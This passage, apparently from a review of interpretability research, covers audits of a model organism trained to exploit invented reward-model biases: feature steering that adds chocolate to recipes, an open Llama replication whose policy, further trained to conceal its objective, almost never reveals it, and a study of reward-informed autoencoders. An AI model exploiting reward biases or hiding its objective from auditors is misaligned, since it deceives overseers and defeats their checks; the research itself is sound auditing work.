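In a second test, searching the training data with one of the policy's chocolate omelette recipes found only other recipes. But while the policy was writing such a recipe, features for reward model biases were active alongside the features for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and found that they caused the policy to add chocolate. This is much better evidence than the first search, because the features affected a response that never mentions reward models.

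Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) returned to hidden goals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace how features influence one another between the prompt and the output, so they can suggest how a feature affects the output, whereas switching the feature off shows only that it does.

The policy represents the fact that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, which is different from scoring recipes as a reward model does. A real reward model with this bias would need only a chocolate feature with a positive reward weight, not the concept of reward models that the policy has and acts on. Anthropic invented the biases, so no reward model had learned them from people's choices, and there were no such model's features to compare with the policy's. The study shows that a policy can use a representation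 of what earns reward, but this policy learned that representation from documents.

### An open replication with a borrowed dictionary

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, along with the model and its training data. They rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. A language model counted how many of the biases each response exploited, and the policy learned to prefer responses with high counts. The policy generalised to held-out biases, but a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning did not. After further training to conceal its objective, the policy almost never revealed it to an automated interviewer.

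The most relevant difference from the original study is the autoencoder. Anthropic trained its own on data that included the documents about biases, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used a public one made for the original Llama model. They summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active wherever the policy exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimal places, country populations in brackets, film recommendations and appeals to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases.

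In the original Llama, the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, but also on text about machine learning. The researchers suggest that the policy has learned a shared mechanism for all these behaviours. If so, training reused an old direction for a new purpose, as in the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in chat models. The label "technical content" would then describe the feature in the original model but not in the policy.

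The evidence doesn't yet establish drift, because Sheshadri and colleagues examined the original Llama on ordinary conversations, not on the policy's own responses. If the original model also activates the feature on needless decimals and film recommendations, the text alone would explain the activation. They also report no test with the feature switched off, so its effect on the behaviour remains unknown. Both checks are possible with the released model.

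### Features for good reasoning or for a complete answer

Researchers can also use rewards to choose an autoencoder's training text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, from August 2026, tests whether this isolates features for good reasoning. The training texts are solutions from a public collection of reinforcement learning runs, with rewards from −1 to 3. The researchers counted solutions with rewards of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and those with rewards of 0.5 or less as bad. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the layer 22 activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed these texts.

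They measured the separation between the two groups with the silhouette score. For each solution, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A value near 1 means the groups form separate clusters, and a value near 0 means they overlap. The researchers also ran a generic autoencoder for the same layer, trained on ordinary text without any reward.

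| | Trained on the selected solutions | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Features chosen because they differ between the groups | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The two figures in the headline comparison, 0.79 and 0.01, come from different rows. With all features included, neither dictionary separates good solutions from bad ones. The gap appears only after the researchers select features that differ between good and bad solutions and measure the separation on those same solutions, which favours a dictionary trained on them. They therefore treat 0.79 as a fit to their own sample. Comparison with a dictionary trained on unselected solutions of the same kind would show whether the reward filter contributed anything, but they leave that to future work.

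Further controls suggest that the chosen features probably track the wording and form of a solution. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases separated good solutions from bad ones with an AUC of 0.84 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Removing all digits and answer markers barely changed the cross-validated figure. A solution's length, whether it closes its reasoning block and whether it boxes its final answer together gave an AUC of 0.70, although this varied widely between test splits. Of the good solutions, 99 per cent had a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones.

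The researchers conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution is complete. They interpret two features, one active on mathematical symbols and the other on words such as "formula", "remember" and "must". They don't claim that either feature causes good reasoning.

Completeness affects the reward, because a program that checks the final answer can't give full marks to a solution that never states one. Training against this program encourages the policy to finish its solutions, so a feature that tracks finishing may be part of what the policy learned from the reward. Labelling that feature "good reasoning" would still be a mistake. The activations also don't have to come from the policy that wrote the solutions, since Llama could represent a finished answer in the same way without any training on the reward.
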